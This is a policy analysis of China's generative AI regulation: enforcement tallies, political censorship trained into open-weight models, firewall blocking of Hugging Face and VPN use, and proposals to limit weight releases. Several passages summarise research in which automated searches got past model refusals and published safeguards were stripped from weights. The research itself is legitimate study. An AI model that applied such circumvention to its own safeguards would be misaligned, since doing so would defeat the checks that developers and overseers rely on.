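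The 14,000 products were not all unfiled. The first phase covered weak content filters, data poisoning and missing labels as well as missing filings and registrations, and the CAC gave no breakdown. The CAC wrote that it had "dealt with" the products, which can mean anything from a warning to closure. *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (MLex, 2026) gives this as "removed" in its English summary, but some of the products may have fixed the problem and stayed online.

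According to the same summary, authorities also removed 1,300 "AI products", which the CAC counts separately from the 14,000. The CAC calls them *shangpin*, meaning goods for sale. It did not describe them, but they were presumably items offered on shopping sites, such as software or accounts.

Authorities also took down nine open-source datasets, the only entry in the three reports that involves the open-source supply chain. None of the published totals has a category for model weights.

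The figures also depend on where officials looked. Shanghai's office had taken down about 2,700 agents and more than 820,000 posts by mid-June 2025. Eight days after TechNode reported this, the CAC announced national totals of 3,500 products and 960,000 items. If both counts used the same definitions, Shanghai accounted for roughly three-quarters of the products and 85% of the items. Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* attributes the city's results to work with 15 major platforms. It seems more likely that Shanghai's platforms searched harder or counted more, though the city may have had far more violations than other places.

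### The missing total

The CAC reported that 1,586 services had filed or registered by the end of June 2026. Nobody has published how many should have, so the compliance rate cannot be calculated from public figures.

The campaign figures are not enough to establish the compliance rate. If all 14,000 products from the first phase of 2026 were unfiled services, the rate would have been about 10%. If only 1% were unfiled services and the rest had other faults, it would have been about 92%. Both shares fit the published figures, and both rates assume that officials found every unfiled service in the country.

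Comparing one year with the next doesn't help much either. The first phase of the 2026 campaign dealt with four times as many products as the first phase in 2025. Over a similar period, the number of people in China using generative AI grew by a factor of 2.4, from about 249 million to 602 million, according to *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) by CNNIC, the state body that surveys internet use. The faster rise in products dealt with could mean that violations had multiplied, that offices had got better at finding them, or that the CAC had widened its definitions.

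A regulator could estimate the compliance rate by taking a random sample. CNNIC counts 4.38 million websites in China, using the industry ministry's records. Officials could draw tens of thousands at random, use software to find those that offer generative AI, and check each for a filing or launch number. They could do the same with apps and mini-programs. Repeating this every few months would show whether compliance was rising. Sites hosted abroad would be missing from the sample and would need a separate search.

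Officials could also use two independent searches to estimate how many unfiled services both had missed, as ecologists do when counting animals. If one search finds 200 unfiled services, another finds 150, and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 30, or 1,000. The searches found 320 different services between them, so they missed about 680. Officials would have to record the services found in the first search but not close them until the second was over. The estimate would be too low if some services were hard for both searches to find.

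How long a service stays online matters as much as whether officials eventually find it. The CAC's total rises by one whether an unfiled chatbot closes after two days or after a year with a million users. The median time from launch to removal, preferably weighted by the number of users, would reflect that difference.

How often closed services return may be the most important measure for open-weight models. Closing a website does not delete the weights on the operator's computer, and the operator can put the same model behind a new address and name. The CAC could follow a sample of closed services for 90 days and report how many came back. It has published no such figure, but the campaigns offer a hint that the same kinds of content return. Eight months after the broadcasting regulator acted on AI-altered dramas, the CAC's September list of example cases opened with AI-altered versions of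 *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*. The February action targeted labelling, and China Daily (2026) reported that the regulator was announcing more labelling penalties in April. The first phase of the 2026 campaign took up missing labels again.

### Large audiences and the long tail

One reading of this record is that the regime reaches nearly every service with a large audience, and that the services it misses hardly matter. A chatbot needs app stores, advertising, payment systems and word of mouth to gain millions of users, and each of these makes it easier for regulators to find. The CAC's September statement names the best-known assistants, including ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot, as services that had tightened their controls.

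Use also seems to be concentrated in services that have filed. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported in January that the city's leading models had 1.439 billion registered users. This is more than twice the number of generative AI users CNNIC found nationwide, so many people must have several accounts, and some users may be abroad. Even so, a few large services clearly account for a great deal of use.

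On this reading, nearly all users could be on services that comply even if few services do. If 1,000 unfiled services had 5,000 users each, with no overlap, they would reach five million people, less than 1% of the 602 million users. A government mainly concerned with what the general public reads could accept that.

On the other reading, enforcement comes in occasional campaigns and leaves many small services unchecked for most of the year. The dates and numbers fit this well. The CAC launched large campaigns at the end of April in two successive years, and the second turned up thousands of non-compliant products almost three years after the Interim Measures took effect. Three registration penalties were issued in Shanghai over a period when platforms there took down 2,700 agents, which suggests that most of the work was removing content rather than checking who had filed. Alien Chat also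 gathered many users before its operators went to prison, so an app can become fairly popular before anyone stops it.

The two readings are compatible, since one is about users and the other about services. The evidence for a long tail of unfiled services is stronger, because regulators keep finding them in enforcement campaigns. The claim about large audiences is plausible but rests on inference, because the CAC does not publish user numbers for the services it closes and CNNIC's total does not separate users of filed services from users of unfiled ones. A closed service with tens of millions of users would be strong evidence against the claim, but none appears in the published cases.

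Open-weight models probably increase the number of small, unfiled chatbots, because someone who wants to launch one can download a capable model and run it on a single rented server. If such a service stays small and draws no complaints, it may well last until the next enforcement campaign, and perhaps beyond it.

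## Content limits trained into the model

People who run a model privately file nothing with the CAC, but the company that developed the model may have filed, and may have trained it to pass the official tests without filters. If the company publishes those weights, every copy keeps the effects of that training. A register of public services could therefore shape private use without officials having to find private users.

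Filing covers a service, so it affects downloaded models only if the company publishes the version that officials tested.

### Filters and training

A filter is a separate program that checks requests to the model or its answers and blocks some of them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a filter restricts only the provider's own service. Trained limits come from fine-tuning the model on examples of the answers it should give, which changes the weights.

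In January 2025, when a user asked about the suppression of the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang, DeepSeek's app displayed paragraphs on human rights violations and then replaced them with a stock message, Fortune (2025) reported. A filter outside the model had removed the model's answer.

Other filters act before the model receives the question. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with information operations, found that Moonshot's API rejected 55 of 200 prompts containing claims critical of China. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that Moonshot's own API refused 20 finance questions sent to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". The model answered all 20 when the same requests reached Moonshot through another company's service, so its weights can't have caused the refusals.

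Political limits can also block questions that have little to do with politics. In the same finance test, three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor maker. The company's annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, which apparently triggered the refusals.

### Refusals and slanted answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked each model every question 100 times, in separate conversations.

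| Model | Country | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

Some of the answers that Chinese models did give were wrong. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, however, were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

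Two of Pan and Xu's results suggest that regulation contributed to the refusals. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology cannot explain all of it. The version of ChatGLM they tested, which refused least, was released before the Interim Measures took effect, though ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. They also tested the models through APIs, so the refusal rates may reflect filters as well as training.

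To test what triggers refusals, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented town. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 29% of those set in invented towns. Kimi, for example, wrote a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to write one for Chinese cities. American models refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, so some of the caution about China is not specific to Chinese developers.

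The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to help organise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which tolerates a good deal of criticism but removes posts that could mobilise people.

The language of the question also matters, but the measured effect depends on which responses a study counts. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models asked in Chinese often deflected rather than refusing outright, for instance by pointing the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so a study that counts only refusals will miss many of them.

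*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, looked for slant rather than refusals. It asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On the ten most sensitive topics, Chinese official positions displaced much of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. The models differed widely. Kimi K2.5 did this in 83% of its Mandarin answers on those topics, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did so in only about 14%, and Qwen's rate was roughly the same in English. When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. An AI model scored the answers, and CEIAS ran each question only once.

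A state's views can get into a model's weights through training data as well as through registration. *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in July 2026, found that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made an open-weight model more positive about China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models were also more positive when asked in Chinese than in English. A model trained on Chinese web pages may pick up some of this slant wherever it is developed, even if its developer never deals with the CAC.

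### Tests on downloaded copies

To distinguish limits trained into a model from the developer's filters, researchers have to run the weights themselves or use a host that doesn't apply those filters. Early reports differed. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) stated that censorship appeared to be absent when the model ran locally. Fortune found the censorship far less consistent in the small versions that fit on a personal computer.

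Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, showed that the full-size R1 carried political limits in its weights. They collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 answered with a refusal or a stock statement favourable to China, after discarding any that American models flagged as harmful. R1's 100% censorship rate on this set is uninformative because they selected only questions it censored. A more informative test used 30 newly generated questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics.

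They then tried the original set in other languages and on other DeepSeek models, including six small ones "distilled" from R1, meaning trained on its answers.

| Model | Language | Censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 13.4% |
| Six small models distilled from R1 | English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

The last row probably explains the confusion, since most people who tried "DeepSeek" on a laptop were running a distilled model. The V3 figure doesn't fit as well with the idea that registration determines what the weights contain. The same company released V3 and R1 within about a month under the same rules, yet V3 censored roughly one-seventh as many of the questions. The developer seems to decide how far to go beyond any minimum a regulator sets.

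The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a later test with more questions, in which Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

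*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature, a recurring pattern of activity, linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. This is direct evidence that the models learned the feature, since the model files don't include a filter.

These tests are good evidence that political limits are built into the weights of some Chinese models and show most when the user writes in Chinese. They don't show how much of the refusal measured through APIs would remain on a private machine. CEIAS acknowledges this about its own results, and nobody seems to have put the same large set of questions to one recent model both through an API and on a private machine.

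### How long the limits last

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that other people can remove trained limits from published weights, and that research from May 2026 found this quick to do.

Limits can also disappear without anyone meaning to remove them. The American company CTGT trained a model for financial work on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the new model did not inherit the political censorship. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while CTGT's answered that the evidence showed they existed. The test used 152 pairs of questions and only one pair of models, and CTGT cannot explain why the limits did not carry over.

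Naseh and colleagues offer a likely explanation. When they added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its maths and science scores. Limits seem to pass to a new model when its training data include examples of them, and a company that trains a model for finance has no reason to include any. The experiment also suggests that a developer can satisfy a content regulator by adding a small number of examples, though the model began to censor other topics too.

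Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, describes two approaches. Tamper-resistant designs aim to make a model's safeguards hard to undo, while "unlearning" aims to erase selected knowledge from the model altogether. Critics have found that these techniques either weaken useful abilities or fail against people who try to get around them. Petropoulos and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss the techniques, but a government could not rely on either today.

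Political limits look especially hard to make durable, because the models often contain the information they withhold. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. For 72 of them (about 11%), the model's written reasoning included the topic's key terms but its final answer included none. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them. Three Chinese models classified 95% of simple political criticism as harmless, in that it did not organise anyone, but the Chinese models refused 42% of such requests when asked for help.

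Leaving the knowledge out of the training data would presumably last longer. Chinese censorship already does some of this. Pan and Xu note that information about protests is largely missing from the Chinese-language internet. But developers also train on foreign text, and a user can paste a news article into the conversation and ask about it.

A regulator could instead assume that the safeguards will fail and ask how dangerous the model would be without them. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model posed no greater danger than others already available. A state worried about weapons or hacking could require such a test before release. The test would be of little use to a state worried about political speech, because any capable model can write an essay criticising the government once its safeguards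 are removed.

### Whom the limits reach

Most people who download a model probably use it as released, with the developer's content limits in place. A student writing an essay or a hospital drafting notes has little reason to look for an altered version. Pan and Xu argue that these limits have the strongest effect on people who know least about a subject, because they ask in order to learn and may not notice what an answer leaves out. A bland reply is also less conspicuous than a blocked website. If the state wants to influence what the general public reads, trained limits can help even on computers it never inspects.

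Trained-in content limits do much less against people with a reason to get around them. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to get past the refusals of Chinese models, and obtained answers to 74.5% of the English requests that the models had first refused. The models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. The refusals seem designed to stop users such as protest organisers, who are also the most likely to keep trying. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have already published versions of R1 that answer previously suppressed questions, so a determined user does not need technical skill.

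Trained limits also cover only what the developer chose or was required to train for. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with possible military uses, and that the model refused none of the tasks. The article cites the Stanford researcher Graham Webster, who notes that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse of this kind. A register that tests mainly for political answers will mostly lead developers to train in political limits.

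Time weakens the effect as well, because a copy downloaded last year keeps last year's limits when a new subject becomes sensitive.

The largest gap is that none of this applies to foreign models. The American models in Pan and Xu's study, whose developers never had to satisfy the CAC, refused fewer than 3% of the questions in Chinese. To keep such models off private computers, the state would have to stop people from getting the files.

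## Blocking downloads and the record of the Chinese firewall

China already has a system for keeping foreign material from its residents. The Great Firewall filters traffic between Chinese networks and the rest of the internet. When someone in mainland China tries to open a blocked site, such as Hugging Face, the filters break the connection or return a false address.

### How Hugging Face became unreachable

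According to GFWeb, a project that continuously tests millions of websites from inside and outside China, the firewall blocked ChatGPT on 2 March 2023 and Hugging Face on 7 May (Chiu, 2024, for the news site Rest of World). A day later, a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, said they could not open Hugging Face. According to L-Squared, in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, an anonymous article for ChinaTalk, service resumed shortly afterwards but had failed again by 12 September. In October, a Hugging Face spokesperson confirmed the problem to Matsakis (2023), in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*, and said the company could do little about government regulations.

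No Chinese authority seems to have explained the block. Matsakis and L-Squared both suspected that the Interim Measures were the reason, since Hugging Face let visitors try models that nobody had filed in China. This explanation fits the September outage, which began about four weeks after the Measures took effect, better than the one in May, when they were still a draft. L-Squared thought the authorities might also want to push developers towards Chinese platforms.

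The authorities have been gentler with GitHub, Microsoft's library of software code. They have blocked it several times, including briefly in October 2023, but have always restored it, probably because many Chinese programmers could not do their jobs without it. Hugging Face had fewer defenders. A Beijing engineer spent weeks phoning and emailing government bodies to get it unblocked, and each passed the matter to another. The engineer's running account on Zhihu received 1,000 upvotes before it disappeared in mid-October.

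The latest firm measurement of the block is from June 2026, when Voidly (2026), a project that monitors internet censorship, listed China among 16 countries whose networks block Hugging Face. It also found China blocking ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and the chatbot from the French company Mistral. On 30 November, Voidly's *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?* showed no result because the project had paused its checks to review a data source. There is no sign that the authorities have lifted the block since June.

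The firewall blocks whole sites regardless of which models they host, so most people in China can't open a site where Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes Kimi's weights.

### What Chinese sites offer instead

The best-known domestic alternative to Hugging Face is ModelScope, which Alibaba set up in November 2022. At the end of July 2023 it had just over 1,000 models and claimed two million developers, according to L-Squared. Hugging Face had more than 365,000 models in October 2023. Other Chinese sites also lagged far behind. A search for Llama on Gitee, a Chinese counterpart to GitHub, found about 200 results, compared with over 9,000 on Hugging Face. Chinese companies also seemed reluctant to put their models on a competitor's hub.

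Chinese sites have since become much more useful, though they are still smaller. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) found that by April 2025 the popular models on ModelScope and OpenCSG, a similar site, were also on Hugging Face. Foreign models are also available in China through ModelScope, which has carried copies of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared there after its release in August 2025. Nobody seems to publish a count of the foreign models there, so it is hard to say how complete the selection is.

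TMTPost's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？* reported in August 2026 that Hugging Face had more than three million models and concluded that China still had nothing comparable. The article followed a report that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. OSChina, the company behind Gitee, responded to the news by warning that China's AI industry should not depend on an overseas platform. OSChina was preparing to list its shares and had an interest in saying so, but the warning would make little sense if Chinese developers had stopped using Hugging Face after the block.

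The Cybersecurity Law requires a Chinese model library, unlike a foreign one, to verify the identity of people who publish on it, remove illegal content that it finds, keep records and report to the authorities. If the library also lets the public chat with a model on its pages, the Interim Measures can apply to that service. These duties give officials a company to contact and a way to identify uploaders. They help less with judging the files, because a moderator can read a dataset but can't find a forbidden sentence in a model's billions of weights. This may be why the CAC reported removing datasets but no models in its 2026 campaign. Whether the law limits the publication of weights as such is a separate question.

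### A website and a file

A block that works most of the time is enough to make a foreign newspaper or social network of little use, because people need to keep returning to the site. But a user only has to download a model file once, and can then run it offline and copy it as often as they like.

Suppose the firewall blocks 99 of every 100 attempts to reach a foreign site. Someone who tries to read the site once a day gets through on three or four days a year and will probably give up. But if 300 people each try once to download the same model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That person can then pass the file to the others without it crossing the border again.

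The calculation treats each attempt as independent, which overstates the downloaders' chances, because a filter that stops one connection will usually stop others of the same kind. But China permits approved VPNs (virtual private networks), which route traffic through another computer so that the local network can't see which site the user is visiting. The authorities can monitor these VPNs, and businesses use them to reach foreign services. L-Squared expected researchers at companies and universities to keep their access to Hugging Face in this way. A single researcher with lawful access could bring in a model for a whole institution.

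Large model downloads are somewhat easier for the firewall to notice than small ones. Batke and Edelson (2026), in *Behind the Great Firewall*, analysed leaked records of internet traffic in Xinjiang, in north-west China, from 2023. The foreign apps tracked in the records, including Google, WhatsApp and Twitter, together moved just under 320 gigabytes a day. A single copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.4 terabytes with 4-bit weights, would equal more than four days of that traffic and would be hard to overlook. A model with three billion parameters takes up only 1.5 gigabytes, slightly more than one address in the records exchanged with Google in a week.

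Blocking therefore works least well against small models that people can run at home. It works better against the largest models, but those need a data centre, and the best of them are Chinese anyway.

The block still causes some problems for people who can get the files. Models go out of date, so users need a new file for each release, and each one may arrive late. People also use Hugging Face for its datasets, discussions and tools that fetch files automatically. The Beijing engineer told China's cybersecurity emergency centre that the block had made training models almost impossible. One Zhihu commenter predicted that China would "inevitably be behind" in AI.

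That prediction was wrong. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reported that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face itself. Perhaps Chinese developers kept getting what they needed from abroad, or perhaps they needed less of it than they feared. The public record isn't enough to tell which, because no central source records where open models run, as Meinhardt and colleagues note.

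### How many people get past the firewall

Earlier estimates of VPN use in China ranged from 3% to 30% of internet users. Batke and Edelson narrowed the range using more than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells surveillance and censorship technology. In a trial, Geedge had monitored traffic on the three main carriers in Xinjiang. Batke and Edelson read its weekly reports on two of those carriers from January to July 2023.

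Foreign traffic averaged just over 4% of the total and never reached 6%. Google, the foreign service with the most visitors, drew connections from about 48,000 internet addresses a day. Batke and Edelson doubled this to allow for missing data and rounded up to 100,000 people, or 0.4% of the region's population, as a minimum estimate. They concluded that the true share was in the low single digits and would probably be in single digits nationwide even if VPN use were two or three times as common elsewhere.

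The 4% is a share of traffic, not of people, so someone who uses a VPN for a few messages a day adds almost nothing to it. Several people can share an address, while many of the connections to Google carried too little data to load a page. Fear suppresses use in Xinjiang, where the state has punished people severely for having WhatsApp on their phones. The human rights group HRIC (2026) observed that the low figures could reflect either successful blocking or fear of trying. Still, ChinaFile's *IV. Evading the Locknet* also put national use below 10%, and a figure near 30% now looks very unlikely.

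The national average for VPN use is probably a poor guide to how well the firewall can block AI models. ChinaFile suspects that VPN users are concentrated in wealthier cities, and Batke and Edelson expect more of them in provinces such as Zhejiang and Guangdong, where software engineers use VPNs to share code. Those engineers are also among the people most likely to want a foreign model and to know how to run it.

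The state has tightened its controls since the leaked data were recorded. Chinascope's *Documents on China’s Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* describes a campaign that began in April 2026 and appeared to involve several departments, though its account relies on leaked or reported documents. HRIC reports that LetsVPN, a well-known service, announced that it would leave mainland China at the end of that month.

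### Penalties for using a VPN

China bans people from providing VPNs without approval, and it can punish users too. Zukas (2026), in *Internet Freedom Weekly*, gives maximum fines of 15,000 yuan (about $2,000) for individuals and 100,000 yuan for distributors. Zukas, who writes for a VPN seller, attributes the fines to regulations from 2024, but State Council rules from the 1990s on international connections already set the same 15,000-yuan maximum. The authorities can also confiscate income they consider illegal. L-Squared mentions a programmer who lost three years' salary this way after using a VPN, which may have frightened developers more than any fine.

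The Ministry of Public Security's draft cybercrime law would go further by forbidding the "illegal production, sale, provision, or use" of circumvention tools (Article 14, Jamestown Foundation translation). Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that the bill would write existing bans into cybercrime law. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* still listed the bill as not enacted in mid-2026.

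Much of the recent pressure has come from universities and employers. China Digital Times (2026), a site that documents Chinese censorship, compiled a timeline of such measures from September 2026 onwards. A college in Yiwu awarded a 170,000-yuan contract for a system that links cross-border traffic to individual accounts and recognises at least 200 circumvention services. A finance university in Beijing told students not to install circumvention tools even if they could not find the academic papers they needed. A medical university in Guangxi reposted an article about a student who received twelve months' probation and a note on their permanent record after repeatedly getting past the firewall and sharing screenshots in a dormitory chat.

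The timeline draws on posts by the X account "Teacher Li", which relies partly on reader submissions, so some incidents are hard to confirm. The contracts and university notices are better evidence than the personal stories. If those documents are representative, the pressure is now heaviest on students, who are also among the people most likely to experiment with a downloaded model.

### Why most people don't try

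The firewall can be bypassed, even though few people use VPNs to do so. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that much Chinese censorship works by making information take more effort to reach, which she calls friction. A blocked site is still available to anyone who will spend enough time or money, but most people don't care enough about any one site to bother. The few who do are typically better educated, richer and more interested in politics. Friction also provokes less anger than punishment, because a slow or missing page is easy to mistake for a technical fault.

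Yuyu Chen and David Yang's *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) reports an 18-month experiment that tested demand for content blocked by the firewall. It involved nearly 1,800 university students in Beijing, some of whom received free access to the uncensored internet. Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students who were offered it didn't use it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

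Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, partly through quizzes with small rewards. These students kept reading it after the encouragement stopped, so low demand was partly a matter of habit. Their knowledge, political attitudes and plans also changed. They passed some of what they had learned to other students, but too little for it to spread far, so a censor could tolerate quite a few people getting through.

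People respond differently to censorship when it takes away something they already use. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, tracks social media users before and after China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. About half of the Instagram users who had been posting from mainland China stopped, but millions of people acquired VPNs. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier. Users who had shown no interest in politics began reading blocked Wikipedia pages on political subjects and following Chinese activists.

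The leaked Xinjiang data contain a smaller example of hidden demand. In late May and early June 2023, WhatsApp's user base on one carrier grew by several orders of magnitude. Batke and Edelson suspect that a technical change briefly let the traffic through, or that a new circumvention tool worked for a while.

### What this means for models

The inconvenience of getting around a block should deter casual users of foreign models, as it does casual readers of foreign news. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, told Chiu that blocking AI sites might not stop developers but would make the tools harder for an average person to use. Someone who wants help with an email can easily use Doubao or Qwen and has no reason to look for Llama.

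China is an unusually favourable case for the censor because it has domestic substitutes for foreign models. A country whose developers relied on foreign models would be blocking something that many people wanted and couldn't replace. People may also want a good model more than the students in Chen and Yang's study wanted foreign news, because a model saves its users work every day.

The Instagram result suggests that timing matters too. When China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, its users there were mostly specialists, and some had lawful ways to reach it. Users complained bitterly on Zhihu, but there is no evidence of a rush like the one that followed the Instagram block. A government that suddenly cut off models already built into thousands of companies' software would give many more people a strong reason to get around the block. Announcing the date in advance would probably not help, because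 people could download the files before then. Nobody has measured such a rush for model weights, but people need access to a file only once, whereas they need continued access to a social network.

A state that only wants most people to use approved services can tolerate these losses. They matter much more if a single copy can do serious harm.

### Uses that need no audience

Even if Beijing tightened the firewall, people in China could still download strong models, because Chinese companies keep publishing them openly. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, asks why officials allow this when they could stop it.

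Webster argues, in part, that privately run models pose little political danger in China. Using one to organise opposition means reaching many people, which requires platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts. The models also have some political limits built into their weights, and the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Officials can therefore leave the models alone and trace people who spread their output.

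Good evidence supports the part of Webster's argument about platforms. Even TMTPost asks commenters to link a phone number, citing the real-name rule in the Cybersecurity Law. Chen and Yang found that information spread only weakly between students, which also suggests that one person with an uncensored model would have a limited effect. The other two supports are weaker, because people have removed political limits from published weights and much smaller models can write a leaflet. But the argument holds without them, since a leaflet from any source still has to reach readers through a monitored platform.

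The argument doesn't extend to hacking. Someone can use a model to find a flaw in a company's software and write code to exploit it without posting anything or needing followers, so identity checks on social media wouldn't detect the attack. Police may trace it through the victim's records, but only after the damage is done.

Webster accepts this and thinks cyber threats could well push Beijing towards tighter control. Webster cites a joint US–UK government analysis that found Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits, but gives two reasons why this was not enough to end open releases. China was already vulnerable to sabotage and espionage by powerful states, and a model becomes dangerous only when used by someone with the necessary skill and computing power.

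The second reason has weakened since August. In October, Epoch AI reported attacks on Firefox by GLM-5.3 that a small criminal group could afford, though running such a campaign still takes some expertise.

Webster also suggests that Beijing can wait because American models are ahead. If a new capability causes a disaster, it will probably happen in the United States first, and officials will have time to hold back the next Chinese release. Webster put the lead at roughly six months, which is still about right for hacking. With that lag, October's open models had caught up with closed models from around the time in spring 2026 when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, but not necessarily with Mythos itself. Chinese releases continued, including Kimi K3.1 Pro.

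Biological weapons raise the same difficulty, since a person trying to make a pathogen wants to keep it secret. Webster thinks a convincing demonstration of this danger could lead to new controls, but that officials might prefer requiring safer training to banning open releases. Fraud is an intermediate case, because a scammer has to contact victims, usually through accounts or payment systems that check identity, but can do so one at a time without posting anything in public.

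If Beijing decided that a Chinese model was too dangerous to circulate, the firewall would be of little use, because the files would already be inside China. Officials would have to stop the developer from publishing them.

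## Restricting who may publish or host a model

Any number of people can run an open-weight model, but only a few companies publish the strongest ones, and most users get them through a handful of download sites and cloud companies. Regulators know who these companies are, so the state can make rules for them without having to find private users. Companies with offices and bank accounts in the country have something to lose, so they usually follow an order even if nobody checks.

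A rule on who may publish or host a model can achieve much more before the model's release than after it. Until the weights are published, the developer controls every copy, so one order can keep the model out of circulation. After release, an order can make a site delete its file or a cloud company stop running the model, but other people keep the copies they have made. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, proposes tiers in which a developer's freedom to publish depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may release an advanced model openly.

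A government can stop only developers under its jurisdiction from publishing a model. The US government could try to stop Meta or Amazon, but it has no such power over the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days before publishing the weights. American officials had time to test the hosted version but no legal means of delaying the release. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so the Chinese government is better placed than any other to stop publication.

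### China's three tiers

China's filing rules cover services offered to the public. They do not require a developer to get approval just for publishing weights. In 2026, scholars and officials began to discuss a more direct limit, which Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, call "tiered governance". The Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on the subject in May, where Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three levels of control:

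| Kind of technology | Control |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | A filing with the regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | A security assessment and substantive export controls |
| Core technology that bears on national security | In principle no open release, or a limited one within a strictly controlled scope |

It is hard to decide which models belong at which level. Another scholar, Huang Li, would base the decision on danger and list the models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model whose published weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read strictly, the computer systems test would already cover GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI found could build working attacks on Firefox. It might also cover most strong coding models, since finding flaws in software is part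 of programming.

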